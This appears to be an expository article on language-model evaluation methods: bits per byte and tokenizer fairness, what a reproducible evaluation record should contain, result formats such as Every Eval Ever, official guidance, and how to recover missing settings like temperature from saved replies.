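In the "handstand" example, both models score 16/9, or 1.78 bits per byte. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2's tokenizer averages 0.293 tokens per byte on their data, so a model that uses it and has a loss of 3.5 bits per token scores 1.03 bits per byte. If another tokenizer produced 10 percent fewer tokens for the same text, a model using it would get the same score with a loss of 3.89 bits per token.

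The usual argument for such measures comes from a 2019 blog post by Sabrina Mielke. Mielke says in *Fair comparisons for generative language models* that the post was an angry response to a paper claiming that its results couldn't be compared with earlier ones because the text had been split differently. Results are comparable if they all use the same denominator, and *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) follows this advice by dividing by the number of words. Gao and colleagues preferred bits per byte.

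Bits per byte is now standard. EleutherAI's evaluation harness reports it along with perplexity per byte and perplexity per word, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) calls all three "tokenization-agnostic". On any one text they rank models identically, because each starts by dividing a model's total log-likelihood by the text's byte or word count, which is the same for every model. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, documentation from an open project that trains language models, uses bits per byte to compare its own models with others such as Qwen3. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare models that read bytes with models that read tokens.

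*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of text prediction, recommends training all models with one vocabulary where possible and treats bits per byte as the best compromise otherwise. One concern is that bits per byte counts only the probability a model gives to the canonical tokenization. If a model gives "hand" a 30 percent chance as one token and a 1 percent chance as "h" followed by "and", the word's total probability is 31 percent, but the measure counts only 30. *Paloma* cites evidence that this usually changes the result by less than 0.5 percent. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) treats the tokenizer as part of the model and accepts comparisons per word or per character only between models with the same tokenizer.

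### A test on models that have learned nothing

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) argue in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* that bits per byte is not neutral between tokenizers either. Their test uses an untrained model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, each token takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so the score is tokens per byte times $\log_2 V$. A larger vocabulary reduces the number of tokens but increases the bits per token. If these effects cancelled out, all such models would get the same score.

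Bytes and characters don't give a fair common unit. Schaeffer and Koyejo trained byte-pair encoding on 10 gigabytes of English web text and counted the tokens in a separate gigabyte at every vocabulary size from 256 to about a million. The middle columns of the table below follow from their results.

| Vocabulary | Bits per token | Tokens per byte | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 8.0 | 1.000 | 8.00 |
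| 24,114 | 14.6 | 0.222 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 0.197 | 3.93 |

The score was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Increasing the vocabulary from there to a million reduced the number of tokens in the text by 12 percent but raised the bits per token by 37 percent. The best vocabulary size was 8,271 for program code, 504 for Hindi and 117,360 for Russian, while for Chinese the score was still falling at the largest size tested. The score also depends on the tokenizer's algorithm. Two published tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte, and only one of them allows merges across spaces.

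The untrained models differ because their tokenizers have already learned which strings are common. These strings have their own tokens, so even a random choice from the vocabulary is more likely to produce English than a random choice of bytes. A tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of equal length learns nothing from data, and its untrained model scores exactly 8 bits per byte whatever the block length.

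### Bits per byte and task scores

A lower score in bits per byte does not necessarily mean better results on tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, an untrained model that had to choose an answer letter got 22.95 percent right at every vocabulary size, even though its loss on the correct letters ranged from 4.34 to 10 bits per byte.

Schaeffer and Koyejo then looked at models from TokEval, a collection in which the same network was trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. They compared each model's bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with its score on the same benchmark. If better prediction meant better scores, the correlations would be strongly negative. They were -0.30 for GSM8K, -0.28 and -0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02 for a grammar test.

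Noise explains part of this weakness, because scores vary only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. By the paper's estimate, noise limits the correlation on GSM8K to a magnitude of about 0.66. Correcting for noise would strengthen the correlation from -0.30 to about -0.45, which is still modest. The models also had the same number of layers and the same training documents, so their abilities varied little. Other studies that Schaeffer and Koyejo cite found a much closer relationship among models of different sizes.

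One model can also do worse than another in bits per byte while choosing equally well among answers. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four possible answers, and a model gives each of them a probability of 1/1,024 as the next piece of text. The correct answer takes 10 bits to encode. Of these, 8 bits reflect the low chance that the model writes any of the four answers, and 2 bits reflect the choice among them. If another model gives each answer a probability of 1/4,096, the correct one takes 12 bits, but the choice still accounts for only 2. Across 49 trained models, four benchmarks and two ways of scoring, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that most of the difference between tokenizers came from the part that doesn't affect the choice. Free-form answers add another problem, because a model may spread its probability over many correct solutions while bits per byte is calculated for only one.

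Tomasz Limisiewicz replied in October 2026 that bits per byte should be measured on unseen text of the kind the model trained on, where it gives a good early signal of performance. TokEval partly supports this. On such text, the rank correlation between bits per byte and GSM8K scores was -0.65, close to the strongest that the noise in those scores allows (roughly 0.7). But the correlation was only -0.26 and -0.16 for the two programming tests and +0.11 for the grammar test. When bits per byte was measured on multilingual text instead, the tokenizers with worse values scored better on one of the programming tests. Schaeffer and Koyejo conclude that the GSM8K result doesn't come from better prediction of mathematics problems, since the correlation was only -0.22 when they used the problems' own text. Bits per byte can be a useful signal without measuring the same thing as the test, but it worked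 well on only one of the four benchmarks, so it is a weak basis for choosing a tokenizer.

### Why no measure can have everything

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have all of these properties when two tokenizers' untrained models make different predictions:

- With a given tokenizer, only a model that predicts the true frequencies of texts gets the best expected score.
- Models with identical predictions for every text score equally, no matter how each tokenizer divides it.
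- Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

For example, suppose every text consists of two letters, each a or b. One tokenizer has only the tokens a and b, so its untrained model gives each of the four possible texts a probability of 1/4. Another tokenizer also has the token ab. Its untrained model gives the text ab a probability of 1/3 and the other three texts, which need two tokens, 1/9 each. After rescaling to add up to 1, as the formal proof requires, these probabilities become 1/2 for ab and 1/6 for each of the others.

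Suppose all four texts are equally common. The untrained model with the plain tokenizer then gives each text its true probability, 1/4. Since only the true probabilities may get the best score, this model must beat every other model with that tokenizer, including one trained to predict 1/2 for ab and 1/6 for each of the others. That trained model makes the same predictions as the untrained model with the extra token, so those two must score the same. The plain untrained model must therefore beat the other untrained model rather than tie with it. In bits per byte, they score 1.00 and 1.09. If ab made up half of all texts and the others a sixth each, the untrained model with the extra token would score better, at 0.90 against 1.00.

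Bits per byte gives equal scores to models with identical predictions, but untrained models with different tokenizers can score differently. Loss per token guarantees equal scores in neither case. The unigram-normalised loss subtracts the loss of a simple model based only on how often each token occurs, then divides by the number of tokens. These simple models all score zero, but models with identical predictions can get different scores.

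Measures that give up different properties can rank tokenizers differently. In 2024, Tao and colleagues supported the unigram-normalised loss by showing that it had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across their models. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this correlation came from mixing model sizes, since larger models do better on both measures. It fell to 0.057 when they removed the effect of size. At every model size, bits per character was best with the largest vocabulary tested, about 96,000 tokens, while the unigram-normalised loss was best with a vocabulary between about 10,000 and 48,000.

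### Should untrained models tie?

A defender of bits per byte can reject this demand. In the two-letter example, the untrained models make different predictions, and a measure that gave them the same score would hide that difference. People use a language model's tokenizer and network together, so if the tokenizer contributes to good predictions, a measure of the whole system should count that contribution. Schaeffer and Koyejo accept that bits per byte correctly measures how many bits a tokenizer and network together need to encode a text, but they object to using it to answer other questions.

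The size of the gap before training is also a poor guide to the gap between trained models. The two tokenizers with 200,000 tokens differed by 0.88 bits per byte before training, while all but one of the trained TokEval models had a total score below 0.75, though on a different mixture of text. Most of an initial gap like that must disappear in training, as the network learns which strings are common. The theorem doesn't show how much remains, because its proof allows models that can represent any predictions, and for such models no lossless tokenizer limits the best possible score.

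Bits per byte measures how well the tokenizer and network together predict a text, so it doesn't isolate how much the network itself has learned. Suppose a team changes both and reports fewer bits per byte. The complete system has become better at predicting that text, but the result doesn't show that the new network is better. To find out, the team would have to train both networks with the same tokenizer, and could then compare them by loss per token as well.

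Bits per byte is a sound way to compare complete systems with different tokenizers if every model predicts the same text under the same conditions. These conditions include the amount of context, which is easy to overlook. Testers often cut long documents into pieces that fit a model's maximum input, as *Paloma* describes. If they measure this maximum in tokens, a model with shorter tokens gets less text in each piece and so has less context for its predictions.

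Bits per byte is not a sound way to compare languages, because the number of bytes depends on the script. If a model needs 130 bits each to predict an English sentence and its Burmese translation, it scores 1.0 bit per byte in English and 0.28 in Burmese, though the two sentences were equally hard to predict. Comparing the total bits for translations of the same text avoids this problem. Cotterell and colleagues did much the same in 2018 by dividing every language's total by the number of characters in the English version.

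## What should be recorded, and what can be recovered later?

A complete record of a run needs about twenty entries. The table gives them for an invented open model, Heron-8B, tested 16 times on a 30-question mathematics exam. A commit identifies the exact version of a program's code, and a checksum is a short string, computed from a file, that changes if the file changes.

| Field | Entry in the example | Why it matters |
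|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 30-question exam, file version 2, all questions | A subset or a corrected file is a different test |
| Model | Heron-8B, October 2026 weights, BF16 | One name can cover several versions and levels of compression |
| Provider and date | Own machine, one H100 GPU, 3 November 2026 | Providers differ and change their service without notice |
| Software | vLLM, commit 4f2a91c; harness, commit 88d03be | Engines and harnesses have different defaults |
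| Prompt | Full text as sent, with chat markers and system message | Small changes in format can change the score |
| Temperature | Sent 0.6, applied 0.6 | It changes every token's probability |
| Top-p | Sent 0.95, applied 0.95 | It removes unlikely tokens |
| Top-k | Sent nothing, applied 20 from the model's configuration file | An unset value can still take effect |
| Repetition penalty | Sent nothing, applied none | Some engines add one by default |
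| Order of sampling steps | Temperature, top-k, top-p | The same numbers in another order give other probabilities |
| Effort | Model has no such setting | A blank could mean that the tester forgot |
| Output cap | 32,768 tokens | A lower cap cuts off long answers |
| Why replies stopped | 441 finished, 38 reached the cap, 1 timed out | A cut-off answer is a different failure from a wrong one |
| Runs and seeds | 16 runs, seeds 1 to 16 | They show the noise and allow exact repeats |
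| Settings tried earlier | Temperatures 0.6 and 1.0 on 50 practice problems | The best of several attempts looks better than it is |
| Grading | Last integer in the reply; if unreadable, Claude Opus 4.8 (grading prompt saved, temperature not settable) | The grader can change the score |
| Result | 240 of 480 correct, with a file of all 480 verdicts | An average hides which answers changed |
| Tokenizer | Heron tokenizer, version 1, with checksum | Token counts have no fixed meaning without it |
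| Replies | Text and token identifiers of all 480 | Others can recount and regrade them |

The sampling rows list both the value the tester sent and the value that took effect, because software can reject or change a setting. In NVIDIA's *Evaluation Config Schema*, which describes a settings file for evaluations, temperature 0 means greedy decoding, but users can't currently enter 0. They can instead set top-p to 0, which leaves only the most probable token. Someone who saw only "temperature 0.7" in that run's record would wrongly think the model had picked its tokens at random.

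A blank entry for a setting could mean that the tester kept the default, the model lacks the setting, the provider ignored the value, or nobody wrote it down. The record therefore needs labels such as "default", "not settable" and "unknown" as well as numbers.

Token counts can help check whether a setting took effect. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and includes only pairs in which switching it off verifiably worked. The median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on, so a switch that did nothing would be easy to notice.

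The same study shows why testers should record how replies ended. Sixteen reasoning configurations had used up their output allowance. When the researchers quadrupled the allowance and retested them, the median configuration counted about a dozen items further.

A single yes-or-no field for truncation isn't enough to record how a reply ended. In the evaluation software that Prime Intellect's documentation describes, "is_truncated" covers only token caps, and a reply that runs out of time gets a separate stop condition. A reply marked "false" may therefore have finished or timed out.

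The saved prompt has to match the original character for character. One model in the counting study correctly counted rows of up to 89 a's when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did.

A version number is of little use if the software is no longer available. Of the 200 inference engines that Pape and colleagues found in January 2026, 44 had gone six months without changes to their main code. Testers can guard against this loss by keeping a container, a package that holds the programs in the versions they used. Pape and colleagues ran every engine in a container. Testers need to record the engine and its version for safety results too, because the choice of engine alone changed one model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 percentage points.

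### Why an average isn't enough

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post on a Canadian government site, gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. The confidence intervals for these scores overlap, so the second model may not be better.

Per-question results would make the comparison more precise, because the same totals, 83 and 87, can be stronger or weaker evidence of a difference between the models. Suppose the models differ on only four questions and the second is right on all four. Two equally good models would split four such questions that unevenly one time in eight. If the models instead differ on 36 questions and the second is right on 20 of them, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about six times in ten.

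Researchers can also use the results for each question to find out where variation in scores comes from. In a report for the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use statistical models to estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source.

Some faults do not show in an average score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a harness with published results, and compared their answers with the official ones. On one test, the two runs selected questions by the same procedure but had none in common, because the data software had put the rows in a different order. On another, the official replies from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new replies contained text and had scores that were low but above zero.

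### What existing formats hold

*Every Eval Ever* introduces a common format for evaluation results and converters that translate other tools' logs into it. The table compares the format with what its converters take from two widely used harnesses, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, the latter from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A dash means the converter's description does not mention the information, though the log may still contain it.

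| Information | Inspect log | lm-evaluation-harness log | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness name and version | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Date of the run | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Temperature, top-p, output cap | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Text of each reply | If the log includes samples | If the tester turned on sample logging | Optional |
| Why each reply stopped | Yes | – | No main field |
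| Grading model and its prompt | If the scorer reveals them | – | Optional |
| Tokens per reply | Yes | – | Optional |
| Order of sampling steps | – | – | None listed |
| Tokenizer version, token identifiers | – | – | None listed |

Every Eval Ever makes the harness a required field, which is a good choice. LLaMA 65B has two published MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, and the gap came from using different harnesses. Every Eval Ever keeps both scores as valid records, and readers can see from the harness field why they differ.

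The requirements for dates are weaker. A record must state when it was created, but need not state when the run took place. A contributor who copies a 2023 score into the database in 2026 may therefore leave only the 2026 date, which doesn't help identify which version of a hosted model produced the score.

A run's identifier normally combines the benchmark, the model and the time of the record. In EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, one reviewer asked whether runs of one model with different settings would share an identifier, and the answer was that every run gets its own. But the identifier doesn't show what differed between two runs, so a reader still needs the optional settings.

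A complete log can also leave a value unspecified. Inspect's default output cap is "model specific", according to UK AISI's list of options, so if the cap is unset in an Inspect log, the reader has to look up the default for that model.

Converting a log can lose information. For generated answers, the converter for lm-evaluation-harness keeps only the first response, so a study with several responses per question also needs its original log. If a question has no numeric score, the converter enters zero and marks the answer wrong. A grading fault can then look like a model failure unless the reader checks the original scoring data, which the converter also saves.

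By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Of these results, 71 percent come from one source, the research-paper site alphaXiv, so the total is better evidence of how much there is to collect than of how many evaluators have adopted the format. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that contributors can also send a score to Hugging Face. The score appears on the model's page with a link to the full record, which gives evaluators a practical reason to create full records.

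The optional fields are mostly empty. Averaged over 31 source formats, temperature and the output cap each appear in 23 percent of records. The name of the service that ran the model is missing or unknown for about 99 percent of all results.

Batzner and colleagues accept partial records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. That is sensible for old scores, whose settings may be impossible to recover, but too lenient for new runs, where the tester still has the information. The validation software could apply a stricter rule to new runs, since the format already distinguishes them from results copied out of papers and leaderboards.

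Until formats include the missing fields, testers can record the information in free-form fields. OpenAI's evaluation service lets users attach 16 labelled notes of up to 512 characters each to an evaluation. That is enough space for the order of sampling steps and the tokenizer version, but not for the model's replies.

### What official bodies recommend

Official guidance includes many of the same recommendations but leaves most of the details to the evaluator. NIST published a draft of its voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

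*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) builds on the NIST draft. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science developed it, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The guide recommends using the same scoring rules and graders for every model, though prompts and sampling settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. Evaluators who adjust their method along the way should document what they changed, why, and how the results changed. The example record has a row for earlier settings for this reason.

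The guide also cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity.

ISED's list of minimum disclosures is the most concrete. It covers the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. The named settings include the model version, temperature and prompts. If a second model grades the answers, evaluators should report its version and prompt too. The list doesn't name the output cap, seed or tokenizer, but includes them in a general phrase about other settings that could affect the results. An evaluator could follow this advice in good faith and still leave out the cap, which the audits described earlier found missing more often than the temperature.

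### Recovering lengths from an incomplete record

If a tester saved the text, anyone can recount it in characters, in bytes or with any tokenizer that is still available. If the tester saved the token identifiers, the numbers that stand for tokens in a vocabulary, anyone with the model's tokenizer can recover the exact tokens the model wrote, including unusual splits that a recount from text would miss. Without that tokenizer, the identifiers are useful only for getting the native count. *SyntaxBench* could analyse tokens only for models with a public tokenizer.

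If only a token count survives, published compression ratios give a range. Suppose a share $q$ of an answer's $N$ tokens comes from text that averages $a$ characters per token, and the rest from text that averages $b$. The answer then has

$$C = N\,[\,qa + (1-q)\,b\,]$$

characters, which lies between $Na$ and $Nb$ for any mixture. The *SyntaxBench* averages for English words (3.17) and random strings (1.89) put a 1,200-token answer between about 2,270 and 3,800 characters.

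That range is too low for ordinary prose, because the words in *SyntaxBench* stand alone and running text usually takes fewer tokens per character. *M-GATE* found 4.2 to 4.8 characters per token for most models' English, which puts 1,200 tokens at 5,040 to 5,760 characters. A reader who knows neither the tokenizer nor the kind of text can therefore only narrow the answer to roughly 2,300 to 5,800 characters. If the reader knows that it is English prose from one of these models, the top of the range is only about 14 percent above the bottom.

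Reply lengths sometimes reveal the output cap. If 38 of 480 replies have exactly 32,768 tokens and none is longer, the cap was almost certainly 32,768. An average length alone would not show this, which is another reason to record the token count of every reply.

A reader can recover a tokenizer's efficiency from two perplexities if both come from the same total loss $L$. The logarithm of the perplexity per word is $L$ divided by the number of words, and the logarithm of the perplexity per token is $L$ divided by the number of tokens, so dividing the first logarithm by the second gives the number of tokens per word. Batzner and colleagues report perplexities of 8.79 per word and 5.47 per token for Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a dataset of Wikipedia text, and state that the total loss is identical. Their figures imply 1.28 tokens per word.

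### Estimating the temperature from the text

If the record names the exact version of the harness and the tester changed nothing, the easiest way to recover a missing temperature is to look up the default in the harness's code. Otherwise, the replies contain evidence, because a low temperature produces mostly high-scoring tokens. Anyone with the model's weights can run the model over the saved prompt and reply and compute the score of every possible token at each step.

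Let $s_t$ be the score of the token that the model actually wrote at step $t$, and let $s_{tj}$ be the score of token $j$ at that step. With plain sampling and $\beta = 1/T$, the logarithm of the probability of the whole reply is

$$\ell(\beta) = \sum_t \Big(\beta s_t - \ln \sum_j e^{\beta s_{tj}}\Big)$$

The best estimate is the $\beta$ that makes this as large as possible. The slope of the second term is the average of the scores at that step, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, which is the expected score. Setting the total slope to zero gives

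$$\sum_t s_t = \sum_t E_T[s_t]$$

The best temperature therefore makes the expected score of the sampled tokens equal to the observed average. There is normally only one such temperature, because the expected score falls steadily as the temperature rises. With the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the first example, it falls like this:

| Temperature | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
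| Expected score | 1.851 | 1.727 | 1.671 | 1.575 | 1.320 |

Suppose a model faced these scores 1,000 times and wrote A 752 times, B 196 times and C 52 times. The average score is 1.700, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.75. The standard error of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{T^2}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}_T(s_t)}}$$

or 0.03 in this case. The draws rule out a temperature of 1, under which they would be more than 100 million times less probable than under 0.7. But they can't separate 0.7 from 0.8, which fit almost equally well. Ten thousand draws would separate them.

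Real text usually needs more tokens than this, because many steps are nearly certain at any ordinary temperature. Suppose that, at a temperature of 0.75, a step has two possible tokens and one of them has a 99.99 percent chance. About 65 such steps contribute as much as one step of the example. A benchmark with hundreds of long replies still provides plenty of tokens.

Truncation can make the temperature estimate badly wrong. At temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9, the model in the example writes only A and B, and the expected score rises to 1.731. An analyst who assumed no truncation would estimate the temperature at 0.69. The analyst could detect the mistake from the absence of C, which should appear about 43 times in 1,000 draws at that temperature. They could then fit temperature and top-p together, rejecting any top-p that would have removed a token the model wrote.

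A hidden system message is harder to correct for. An analyst who doesn't have the message computes the wrong scores. Words that the message encouraged then seem less likely than they were, so the estimated temperature is usually too high. An unrecorded repetition penalty or a compressed version of the weights also changes the scores.

Outsiders can't compute the scores for a closed model, so this method fails for many of the models whose temperature is hardest to find out. They may still be able to check which model they were using. In the counting study, the length at which a model loses count, together with its wrong answers around that point, identified the model behind a service. A tester who runs such a counting test on the day of a benchmark and saves the replies can repeat the test later to see whether the provider has changed the model.

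An analyst can't estimate a seed this way but can test a guess. If the engine always gives the same output for the same settings and seed, and every other setting is known, the analyst can use a common seed such as 0 or 42 to regenerate one long recorded reply and compare the two. A complete match would be very unlikely by chance.

### Objections to saving everything

Text takes up so little space that storage is a weak reason not to save it. If the 480 replies in the example average 11,000 tokens, they contain 5.3 million tokens. At four bytes per token, the text takes about 21 megabytes, and the token identifiers take the same again. Saving the score of every possible token at each position would take 1.6 terabytes for this one small exam, assuming a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per score. This is unnecessary for an open model, because anyone with the weights and the saved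 text can recompute the scores, apart from small rounding differences.

Rerunning evaluations costs far more than storing their text. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluations in their database with a mid-priced model and a grading model would cost about $220,000. They assume 1,000 questions per evaluation, each with 100 tokens of input and 20 of output. The text would take up about 110 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

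Leaked test questions are a more serious problem, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. ISED recommends keeping a large part of a test set private. It also suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. This approach also suits safety tests, where publishing a full log of successful attacks would show people how to misuse the model. The public can get a general description of the method, while the developer gets the prompts that worked.

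Evaluators who keep a test private can still publish the settings. They can also release each question's verdict, token count and stop reason under a code number, without the text. Every Eval Ever has an optional field for a hash, a short code calculated from a question and its reference answer. Two laboratories with the same private test can compare hashes to check that they used identical questions. Anyone who guesses a question and its answer can use the hash to confirm the guess, so hashing doesn't fully protect the test.

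Another solution is to bring the model to the questions. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that NIST started a programme in August 2026 to test models on unseen data in a closed environment. The programme begins with image analysis, so it doesn't yet replace private text benchmarks. The operator of such a facility can log everything and release only what is safe, but outsiders then have to trust the operator's record.

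Evaluations that use private data need more caution, because a reply may repeat a patient's history or a company's documents. If the evaluator has to delete the replies, counting each one beforehand in characters, in bytes and with one public tokenizer keeps the lengths comparable. Any grading by a second grader also has to happen before the deletion.

Providers have commercial reasons to keep their engines, default settings and hidden reasoning secret. All 51 managed platforms in Pape and colleagues' survey are proprietary. An evaluator can still record the provider, the date, the request and any version code in the response, and mark the rest "not disclosed". A provider could give the missing values to a trusted evaluator in confidence. It could also publish the length of hidden reasoning in characters alongside the token count, which would let outsiders compare models without seeing the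 reasoning.
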